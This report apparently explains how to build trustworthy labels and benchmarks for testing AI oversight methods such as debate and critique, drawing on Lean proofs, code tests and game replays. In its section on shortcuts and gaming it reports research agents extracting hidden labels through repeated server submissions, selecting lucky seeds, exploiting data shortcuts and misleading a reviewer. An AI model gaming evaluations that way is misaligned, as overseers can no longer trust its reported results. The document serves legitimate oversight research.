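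The same applies to OpenAI's December papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers' further claim that infinitely many such counterexamples exist needs a separate label.

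The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code. This is a case of selective labels, because Lean labels exist only for results that someone managed to formalise. Errors are probably more common among the unformalised results, where overseers would need more help.

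Formalisation has also exposed errors in mathematics that experts had accepted for decades. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom directed dozens of AI agents to produce a Lean version in 24 days. Most of the problems they found were minor, such as typographical errors, but 34 were more noteworthy.

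The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. An answer key based on expert opinion would have correctly marked the theorem as true but wrongly marked its published proof as valid.

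The supply of labelled proofs should keep growing. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that any mathematician with access to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. That would add human-written proofs to a collection that might otherwise be mostly AI-written.

### When a true theorem has a faulty proof

A Lean proof can establish a theorem without showing that the written proof is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

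p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct one, and Lean accepted the result. Labelling the original argument "correct" because Lean accepted its translation would therefore be a mistake.

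Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. They don't say the paper is wrong. The Lean proof establishes its theorem, but the paper's own argument for the lemma still isn't labeled correct or incorrect.

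Test builders therefore have to decide exactly what the judge will assess.

| Question for the judge | Label "correct" requires | Label "incorrect" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | A Lean proof of the theorem | A Lean proof that it is false |
| Does this step follow? | A Lean proof of the same step | A counterexample to the step |
| Is the written proof valid? | Lean proofs of all its steps, in the same order of argument | A counterexample to at least one step |

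*FaithSieve* (2026) similarly treats a Lean result as strong evidence about a written proof only when the result concerns the same step and faithfully expresses that step's claim.

### Where to get false items

A test also needs faulty arguments, but an argument that a system fails to formalise is not necessarily faulty. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that formalisation can fail because the formal statement is badly formed, the library lacks a fact or the search runs out of time. In *LeanSide* (2026), a Lean-based system reviewed 56 student proofs that experts considered fully correct. It marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete, so using its objections as labels would have mislabelled 27% of them.

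*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set close to what an oversight test needs. A model wrote each proof as a series of steps, each an ordinary sentence paired with a Lean version, and never saw whether Lean accepted them. This preserved the mistakes it made while honestly trying to prove the theorem. The first step that Lean rejected and every later step were labelled "incorrect". A second model then tried to separate mathematical errors from failures of the Lean code. The final set has 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs.

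That separation was only partly successful. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to judge samples of rejected steps without seeing the labels. They had removed the proofs where the second model blamed the rejection on the Lean code, and Opus considered 77–93% of the sampled steps from these proofs sound. But it also considered 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest categories of supposed mathematical error. The researchers think most of these steps were correct and their Lean versions had failed for formal reasons.

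This could seriously limit the accompanying benchmark of 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs. If 43% of its incorrect proofs had a sound step marked as the first error, a perfect judge would match the labels on only about 78% of the 200 proofs. Four leading commercial models scored between 72% and 80%, and all four got the same 26 proofs wrong. Those proofs may be hard, but some may have wrong labels. Opus may also have missed real errors, so experts should check a sample before anyone uses the benchmark to measure a small improvement in a judge.

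The labels still contain useful information. A small model trained on them reached 73% on a separate test of proof checking, compared with 63% after the same training on human-labelled steps. It did worse than the model trained on human labels on one of the four outside benchmarks.

A safer way to obtain a false item is to prove it false. In the faulty polynomial argument, the claimed factorisation gives −1 when x = 0, but p(0) is 1. Lean can check this calculation, which proves the step wrong even though the theorem is true.

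Test builders can create such items by removing a necessary assumption from a theorem and having Lean check a counterexample. They can also alter a step in a verified proof, as *FormalRewardBench* (2026) does to produce plausible errors. Lean should then confirm that the altered step is false, because it may reject a proof whose new step is true but needs a longer argument. Models' own mistakes are more realistic than planted ones, but a mistake with no counterexample, such as an unjustified claim that happens to be true, still needs a human label.

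### An oversight test with proofs

With true and false items in hand, a test could work as follows.

1. Researchers choose theorems whose proofs appeared after the release of every model in the test. They check that the formal and informal statements match.
2. They prepare equal numbers of valid and faulty informal proofs, similar in length, subject and style, and remove all Lean code.
3. Each judge reads a proof alone, gives a probability that it is valid and marks the first step that seems wrong. The strong model does the same separately.
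4. Researchers randomly assign judges to a debate, a critique, one-sided advice or extra time without help. Nobody can run Lean or search the web.
5. The judges revise their answers, and researchers score the verdicts and the marked steps against the labels.

In a debate over the polynomial, one side could defend the faulty factorisation while the other asked the judge to try x = 0. A judge who couldn't have found the error could still do the calculation. On a long research proof, the debaters would have to narrow the dispute to a step this simple, and the test would measure how often they succeed.

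Banning overseers from running Lean would be artificial, since overseers of real mathematical work can use it, but the ban makes the test informative about arguments that nobody can yet formalise. To support a claim of performance above the best human, researchers would also have to give mathematicians in the relevant field the same proofs and a realistic amount of time.

### Programs and their tests

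Running a program can prove that it is faulty, but passing a set of tests rarely proves that it is correct. If a fault affects a fraction f of possible inputs, the probability that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ

The RLHF study described earlier used an average of 34 tests per program. That many random tests would miss a fault affecting 10% of inputs only 3% of the time, but one affecting 1% of inputs 71% of the time. Good testers do better by choosing unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a very large number.

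When tests miss a fault, a judge who finds it is marked wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct and the tests catch 30 of the 40 faulty ones. A judge who recognises every fault will match only 90 of the tests' labels, while one who misses the same ten faults as the tests will match all 100. An oversight method could therefore score worse because its critiques reveal faults that the tests miss.

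Tests can also reject correct programs. If a map has two equally short routes between two towns, a test that accepts only one of them will reject a program that returns the other.

Several checks can expose these problems:

- Researchers can compare a fast program with a slow, simple one on thousands of random inputs, which works unless both contain the same mistake.
- They can plant small faults in correct programs and count how many the tests catch, although natural faults may be harder to catch.
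- They can rerun every program on which a judge and the tests disagree, using new inputs based on the judge's objection. They need to examine some cases of agreement too, or they will find only errors that hurt the judge's score.

For some programs, Lean can replace tests with a proof that covers every possible input. However, the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may leave out important requirements. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

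### Replaying a game

The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, which can provide labels that no real event could. As Alexander explains, researchers can replay a saved game many times and observe the range of outcomes with and without a single change.

For example, a question might ask how much building walls will reduce a city's risk of capture within 50 turns. In ordinary games, cities with walls may fall more often than cities without them, because players build walls when an enemy approaches. Replaying the same saved position with and without walls removes this bias, since the enemy is equally close in both versions.

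One replay of each version isn't enough, because chance affects battles and later decisions. Suppose the city falls in 41% of 400 replays without walls and 30% of 400 replays with them. Walls then reduce the city's chance of falling by an estimated 11 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way. More replays would narrow the margin, an option that forecasters of real events don't have.

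In an oversight test, a judge could estimate the effect before and after a debate between two copies of a stronger model. This would address the problem with conditional questions described earlier, where a judge can score better by accepting a false causal claim. Researchers could also generate new saved games, so neither the judge nor the model could remember the answers. They should still measure how well the judge and the model know the rules, since the judge might improve only by learning basic rules from the debate, such as what walls do.

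Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast than a game. The institute's approach assumes that the difference in difficulty between ordinary and causal questions is similar in both. That may be too optimistic, because a saved game contains every fact that affects the outcome, whereas someone forecasting the effects of an election has to work out which facts matter.

### Explanations scored against activations

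Researchers can also use computation to test explanations of what happens inside a language model. Each neuron in the model produces a number, called its activation, in response to a piece of text. A strong model might look at examples and propose that a neuron responds to mentions of golf. A second model, given only this explanation, predicts the neuron's activations on new text. The closer the predictions are to the measured values, the higher the explanation's score.

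No person has to judge whether the description sounds convincing, which matters because Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million neurons, far too many for people to study one by one. In 2024 Choi and colleagues used this kind of score to train an explainer, based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, that outperformed the much larger GPT-4.

For an oversight test, two debaters could defend rival descriptions of the same neuron, such as "golf" and "any outdoor sport". The judge would examine some passages and choose a description. The label would be whichever description better predicts activations on passages that neither the debaters nor the judge had seen. Those passages should include many about tennis and sailing, because otherwise both descriptions might score equally well.

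The score also depends on the model that makes the predictions. An explainer trained to raise the score may learn phrases that this model interprets well but people don't, so researchers should repeat the scoring with a different model. Accurate predictions show when a neuron is active, but to find out what it does, researchers have to change its activation and see how the output of the model that contains it changes.

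### Tasks that still need judgment

Most of these tasks have clear answers, which favours debate and critique. One failing input can settle an argument about a program, but there may be no such decisive evidence on whether an experiment on a small model is relevant to a larger one. Success on proofs and code may therefore not carry over to tasks that need this kind of judgment.

Deciding whether a Lean statement captures an informal theorem is closer to such a task, because the judge has to work out what the mathematician meant. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces a tool to help people compare the two. No checker can confirm a good match in general, but Lean can expose some bad ones. If Lean disproves the formal version of a theorem known to be true, as with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zero, the translation must be wrong. Some of the 398 defects that Ammanamanchi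 and colleagues found are of this kind. Researchers could use them to test whether a critique helps a judge notice the mismatch, after excluding cases where the original problem was false.

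## Checking a label set for shortcuts and gaming

A test can give a false result even when every label is correct. A method may predict the labels from a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test set but isn't what the test should measure. People or AI agents may also tune a method against the scoring system until the score reflects the tuning more than the method itself. Agents make both problems worse, because they can try far more ideas than people and may notice patterns the test's builders missed.

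### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to improve weak-to-strong training. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the agents could share findings on a forum. The researchers removed all labels from the workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned the PGR (the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the method closed).

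Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

The researchers then applied the agents' two best methods to new tasks, changing only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 at checking mathematics answers and 0.47 at checking programs, still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programs. It relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

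A leading method also failed to help a larger model. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done. The tested method corrects the teacher's labels using the untrained student's own preferences, which were too weak in the production data. The researchers suspect that they asked for the preferences too simply.

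### How the agents got round the task

On mathematics and code, the agents found ways to predict the labels without learning from the teacher or using the student's abilities. In the mathematics set, the most common answer to each problem was often correct, so an agent could tell the student to choose it. In the code set, the researchers had mixed solutions from several language models so that no one model's style would matter. But the agents grouped the solutions by likely source and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also wrote tests for the programs and ran them.

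The researchers had not predicted any of this, although they had worked hard to remove such patterns. They kept the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit, and disqualified the entries in which they detected gaming.

The agents could use the scoring server as often as they liked, which created two more problems. One was that an agent could discover a label by changing its answer to one question, resubmitting and seeing whether the PGR rose. If a test has 1,000 questions and the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is 20 percentage points, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the label. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Five labels would barely change the score, but nothing prevented the agents from collecting more.

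The other problem was selecting random seeds. A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so different seeds give slightly different models even when the method is the same. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions, used the server to pick the best, trained the next generation on that model's output, and repeated the process.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed these tricks only when agents were allowed about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents just budgeted their submissions more carefully. Sampling error helps explain why. On the same imaginary test, the score of a model that is 75% accurate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If an agent submits many equally good models with independent errors, the best score will exceed the true accuracy by roughly the following amounts.

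| Submissions | Average gain from luck | Effect on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 points | 0.11 |
| 100 | 3.4 points | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 0.22 |

Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 therefore removes less than a quarter of the gain. Models tested on the same questions tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gains would probably be smaller. Luck on this scale couldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily change which of the agents' methods ranks first.

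### Where the chat labels came from

The labels used for training on the chat task, and for testing on similar material, were human ratings from two collections published by Nvidia. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 people in the United States rated replies for helpfulness and four other qualities, with at least three people rating each reply. The later collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, including specialists in science and programming.

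A high PGR on these items means the student predicts people's ratings almost as well as a student trained on the ratings themselves. As in any test scored against human verdicts, a student that corrects the raters' mistakes loses points. The result is still useful evidence about weak-to-strong training, because the teacher was much weaker than the raters, but it can't support a claim about oversight above human level.

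Quality control doesn't remove this limit. In HelpSteer2, raters' agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. Clearer instructions helped, but the makers also discarded about half of the ratings and dropped about 10% of the samples because raters still disagreed. Agreement after such filtering is weak evidence of how often raters are right. The discarded items may also include many of the hard cases for which people most need an oversight method.

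The study also tested the chat methods on less familiar material from two benchmarks, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Each benchmark takes its labels from a mixture of sources. The table gives the size of each part of the published benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Part | Items | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Mathematics | 529 | Reference answers |
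| RM-Bench | Safety | 441 | Whether the reply refused a harmful or harmless request |
| RM-Bench | Code | 228 | Unit tests |
| RM-Bench | Chat | 129 | Planted factual errors, checked by people |
| RewardBench 2 | Focus | 495 | How a model was prompted to write an off-topic reply |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two language models |
| RewardBench 2 | Safety | 450 | Written criteria, a language model and human checks |
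| RewardBench 2 | Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a human check |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instructions | 160 | A program that checks the instruction |
| RewardBench 2 | Ties | 102 | Human checks of questions with several right answers |

Reference answers and unit tests determine the labels for 757 of RM-Bench's 1,327 items (57%), but programs alone determine the labels for only 9% of RewardBench 2. The published PGR combines familiar and unfamiliar items, so it doesn't show how well the agents' methods did on the independent labels. Researchers who pool labels from different sources should report a score for each source.

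### When something stands out more than the truth

Canavan and colleagues show how methods can fail even when the labels are correct and nobody games the test. They studied methods that learn without labels for the task itself. Some search a model's internal activations for a pattern that separates statements from their opposites. Others feed the model's answers back to it as examples. "Easy-to-hard" methods learn from true labels on a simple task, such as comparing two numbers, and are then applied to a harder one.

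Without labels for the task, a method has no direct way to distinguish truth from any other property that divides the examples neatly. Researchers tested this on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, by adding a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers. They chose the professor's answer at random, so it gave no information about which solution was right, but accuracy still fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

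The effect was stronger with a feature that occurs naturally. The researchers used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When they asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly tracked political leaning, as it should. When they asked whether it was factually correct, most methods still tracked political leaning, except for a group that combined many patterns in the activations.

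The mix of training examples also mattered. In another test, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard method achieved an AUC above 0.75 (guessing gives 0.5). It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, training only on correct solutions made the methods that search activations significantly worse, but training only on wrong ones hardly hurt them.

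To test what happens when some items have no answer, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. If G is the set of truth scores for mathematics, P the set for politics, and μ the average of each set, the measure is

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

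A method's relative confidence is 1 if it gives half the mathematics solutions a score of 1, the other half −1 and every political opinion 0. It falls to 0.5 if the method also gives half the opinions 1 and the other half −1. Every method without task labels had a relative confidence below 0.6, even though some were good at the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that one method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

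These results don't show that every method of this kind will fail, because the researchers didn't test weak-to-strong training or any method that retrains the whole model, and mixing arithmetic with politics is artificial. But some scores may be too high, because the researchers used the true labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true" for the fully unsupervised methods that read activations. One of the agents' methods in the Anthropic study had a PGR of 0.93 but starts from a technique that did badly here, so it would be worth testing on these data sets.

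### The checklist

Test builders can check for these problems in the following order. The early checks take little effort, and a failure on any of them is a reason to repair the data before running an expensive experiment.

| Step | What to do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shortcut-only baseline | Score predictors that use only length, format, source or the commonest answer | A simple predictor comes close to the method |
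| 2. Balance | Equalise right and wrong answers within each source and topic; vary the mix in training | The score depends heavily on the mix |
| 3. Unanswerable items | Add questions with no definite answer | Confident verdicts on those questions |
| 4. Sealed labels | Keep labels and scoring out of reach; restrict feedback | Scores rise when the method hasn't changed |
| 5. Final set | Fix the method, then score it once on unused items | A fall larger than chance would explain |
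| 6. Second domain | Repeat with a different task and source of labels | The gain disappears or becomes a loss |

### Step 1: a shortcut-only baseline

A reply's format alone can reveal whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues point out that in the original RewardBench, correct mathematics replies had the final answer in a box, while wrong ones had it after the heading "# Answer", so a program could have told them apart without doing any mathematics.

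An item's source can reveal just as much about its label. In the command data that Canavan and colleagues used, 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one command from a weaker model, and none of the malicious sequences did. A detector that recognised only that model's commands, and guessed at random on the remaining sequences, would have an AUC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79, which is better than almost every method they tested after training on mostly safe examples. There is no evidence that the methods used this clue, but a more capable system might.

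Builders can find some shortcuts they haven't thought of by training a classifier on the labels while hiding something essential to the task, such as the questions. If the classifier still beats guessing, the answers alone contain a clue to the labels. To measure the effect of style, Liu and colleagues wrote short, longer, and longer formatted versions of each right and wrong reply. When the wrong reply had the more attractive style, a leading model for scoring replies chose correctly only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

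The baseline should also include simple methods that do attempt the task. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave a model one example with a random label before asking it to compare chatbot replies. Its accuracy came within a point of what it achieved with correctly labelled examples. On the task of identifying a male blogger, the model was right about 75% of the time with no examples and 78% with many correct ones, so a more sophisticated method had little room to improve on it. The original study had reported a much wider gap, perhaps because its prompts contained a stray space. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran that study's published code on this task, label accuracy rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%, short of the 80% the study had reported.

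### Step 2: balance

A label set split evenly between right and wrong answers can still contain a shortcut. In the Anthropic study's code task, the researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, but the agents could still learn which source models were more reliable. Suppose one model wrote half the solutions and 80% of them are correct, while another wrote the rest and 20% of them are correct. The set is balanced overall, but an agent that accepts every solution from the first model and rejects every solution from the second will be right 80% of the time. Choosing equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model removes this clue.

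Real overseers may have thousands of safe examples and no malicious ones, so researchers should also use training sets that are 99% and 100% safe examples and compare the results on a balanced test set. They should report accuracy separately for safe and malicious items, so that a method can't score well by calling everything safe.

### Step 3: unanswerable items

Unanswerable items should resemble the rest of the test. In the political experiment, some methods only learned to tell mathematics from politics. A better test might remove a necessary number from a mathematics problem, leaving the subject and style unchanged. The correct response is then "cannot tell", and a method fails if it assigns the same confidence to these problems as to the originals.

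A label set can also mark sound judgments wrong if it lists only one correct answer to a question that has several. RewardBench 2, for example, includes a question that asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. Malik and colleagues check that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and that the right answers' scores don't differ too much from each other.

### Step 4: sealed labels

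An agent can still learn labels that were removed from its workspace if a server's scores reveal them. It is safer to collect the agent's trained model instead of its predictions and run the model on questions the agent has never seen. The agent then can't work out a label by changing its answer to a chosen question and checking how the score changes.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used this design in a follow-up to the Anthropic study. Their agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. A second model read each method's code before training, and another looked for cheating afterwards. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others involved imitating a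 benchmark's format or misleading the reviewer. Only the resubmissions worked, and one reached the top three on its leaderboard. The low rate is encouraging, although the monitors could have missed well-hidden cheating.

The server can also give less feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had it report only whether a model had beaten the previous best. Agents did as well with this single bit as with full scores. Restricted feedback also allows a guarantee. If N different histories of feedback are possible and there are n test items, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most

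√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

except with probability δ. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. This holds at all seven with 95% confidence, provided that the agent never sees the items.

Bertran and colleagues found that repeated testing caused little overfitting in ordinary use. But when they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. To measure the effect of a loophole, researchers can run the same agents once with it open and once with it closed, as *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) did.

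### Step 5: a final set scored once

A test set used to choose the winning method is part of the search, so researchers need one set to guide the agents, another to choose a method and a third for the published score. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) kept these sets separate and used the same ones for every candidate. In earlier work, research agents' results had seemed to get worse as the search went on, and people had blamed overfitting. With separate, fixed sets, the results kept improving, and the researchers concluded that most of the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation.

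A small fall in accuracy on the final set may also be noise. If the selection set and the final set each have 1,000 items and the method is about 75% accurate, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 1.9 points. A fall of three points could easily be due to chance, while a fall of ten would suggest that the earlier score came partly from tuning. Researchers should retrain the method with new seeds before this test. If they change the method after seeing the result, they need new items to test it again.

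The agents never saw one of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks, but the researchers used it to choose among the leading methods before further testing, so they treat it as a selection set for those tests. Their final check was Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model, and they did not use its results to choose anything.

### Step 6: a second domain

Harder questions of the same kind may contain the same shortcuts. In the Anthropic study, the harder mathematics problems came from a competition and the harder programming problems from the same collection as the easy ones. Methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on both harder sets. A second test domain should therefore differ from the first in the task, the source of the items and the source of the labels. For example, a method developed on chatbot ratings could be tested on code with planted bugs or on forecasts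 whose outcomes are known.

It also helps to use several tests during the search. Chen and colleagues gave their agents three to five benchmarks for each kind of behaviour and scored the results by the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The resulting methods also worked on the hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger, whereas tuning on a single benchmark did not generalise. But language models grade some of the benchmarks and the final audit. A method that exploits these graders' biases could pass all of these tests, so at least one domain needs labels that don't depend on a grader's opinion.

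## Assembling a benchmark from several sources of labels

Luck affects whether forecasts come true, planted flaws may be unlike natural ones, and Lean can check only what somebody has formalised. A benchmark that combines several sources of labels can show whether an oversight method works broadly or only with one kind of label.

The following design is an illustration, and its results are invented. It tests assisted critique. A strong model answers a question, a second copy of the model lists the answer's flaws, and a judge decides whether to accept the answer. The judges are lay people and weaker language models.

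### Four parts with different errors

| Part | Question for the judge | What fixes the label | Likely problem | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Will this event happen within three months? | The event | Luck, unclear resolutions | The judge's probabilities become more accurate |
| Research results | Which of two changes to an AI training run will work better? | An experiment with unpublished results | Noisy results, few items | The judge becomes more accurate at predicting research |
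| Planted errors | Which of two versions of a passage contains an added error? | The editor's log | Planted errors may be easier than natural ones | The benefit persists as errors get subtler |
| Proofs | Which of two short proofs contains a false step? | Lean | Covers only formalised arguments | Honest answers beat dishonest ones |

None of these problems affects all four parts, so a benefit that appears in every part is unlikely to come from a flaw in one set of labels. Every question has two possible answers, so random guessing is right about half the time in all four.

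Each part also needs its own precautions. For the research questions, the team should choose at random which proposals to run, to avoid selective labels. Lean should confirm every step of the valid proof and refute a step of the invalid one.

### The arms

Every judge first answers alone. Researchers then randomly assign the judge to one of the arms below, except the fourth, which has no judge.

| Arm | What happens next |
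|---|---|
| Unaided judge | The judge gets extra time to reconsider |
| Plain answer | The judge sees the strong model's answer with no argument |
| Critique | The judge sees the same answer and a critique of it |
| Strong model alone | Researchers score the model's answer directly |
| Wrong answer | The model argues for a wrong answer, and half the judges also see a critique |

Researchers should record the strong model's answer once and show every judge the same text. In Recchia and colleagues' chatbot experiment, there were 72 cases where a participant got a question right after the chatbot had earlier answered it wrongly. In 20 of these, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant's success was weak evidence of good judgment.

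Scoring the model alone as a baseline shows whether the judge adds anything. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI's CriticGPT improved individual reviewers' performance, but the human-model team did not outperform the model alone.

The wrong-answer arm requires knowing which answer is wrong. Nobody knows this for the forecasts, so they have to be left out. For the other parts, researchers can keep the labels sealed by having the model argue for both answers to every question and showing each judge one argument at random. Once the labels are unsealed, this arm consists of the judges who saw an argument for the wrong answer. The remaining judges are useful too, because the agent score difference compares arguments for true and false answers.

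Judges who notice that the model is wrong half the time will trust it less than real overseers would, so researchers should mix these arguments with honest answers. They should also keep the transcripts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with human advisers in which judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A critique can help with such mistakes only if it points the judge back to that evidence.

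### Deference to the strong model

A judge can become more accurate just by copying a model that is usually right. Suppose judges are right 55% of the time on their own, the model is right 75% of the time, and judges adopt its answer in a share d of cases picked at random. Then

accuracy = 0.55(1 − d) + 0.75d = 0.55 + 0.20d

With d = 0.8, accuracy is 71%, a gain of 16 points from judges who haven't evaluated a single answer.

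These numbers match Recchia and colleagues' experiment, where participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards. Participants moved less towards the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, so their copying wasn't completely random. Even so, someone comparing them only with unaided judges would have credited the conversation with the whole 16-point gain.

The plain-answer arm measures how much judges gain from deference. The critique's own contribution is the difference between the critique arm and the plain-answer arm.

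Researchers should also report accuracy separately for questions the strong model got right and wrong. In the example above, judges are right on 91% of the questions the model answered correctly and 11% of those it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had half their participants read arguments for both answers before using the chatbot. Overall accuracy in that group was 73%, not significantly better than the other group's 69%, but the first group did clearly better on questions where the chatbot was wrong. That analysis was exploratory, so the finding is a good candidate for a registered test.

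As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes to study. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only about 74 mistakes on 1,470 questions. The wrong-answer arm provides more wrong answers, although people may react differently to a deliberate argument for a falsehood than to an honest mistake.

### People and weaker models as judges

Model judges cost much less than people. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by models and 507 by people. But model judges can't simply replace human ones. In the same study, five commercial models were already right between 85% and 93% of the time before reading a debate, so they had far less room to improve than people did.

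To imitate mistaken people, the researchers put a false belief about the topic in the models' instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 4% before the debate to 20% afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. A model told to hold a belief may therefore be a poor substitute for a person who holds it.

It would be better to choose the benchmark's model judges by their unaided accuracy on a pilot set. At least one should score about as well as the lay judges, so that a difference between them isn't just due to a difference in unaided accuracy. The model judges should also come from several developers, because a hundred runs of one model show how consistent it is but not how a different model would respond to a critique.

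Both kinds of judge should state their confidence. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. A threshold of 85 gave 75% accuracy but kept only 28% of the judgments. An overseer could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to somebody else, so a method that makes confidence a better predictor of accuracy is useful even if average accuracy stays the same.

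Researchers can calculate majority votes from the individual judgments without collecting more data. In Carro and colleagues' human experiments, majority votes were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

### How many items to collect

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that exists. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive and aim for 80% power. These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84, respectively, in the formulas below.

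If two arms use different items and their true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of items needed in each arm is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

*The Saskatchewan rural health study* used a version of this formula to plan a comparison of farm and town residents. To tell 60% from 65%,

n = (1.342 + 0.574)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question for about twenty minutes of research. At that rate, 1,470 judgments in each of three arms would cost about $77,000. Detecting a difference half as large would roughly quadruple the cost.

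Using the same items in both arms usually reduces the number needed. Researchers then subtract one arm's score from the other's on each item and analyse the differences. If the differences have standard deviation s and the true average difference is d,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² = 7.84 × s² / d²

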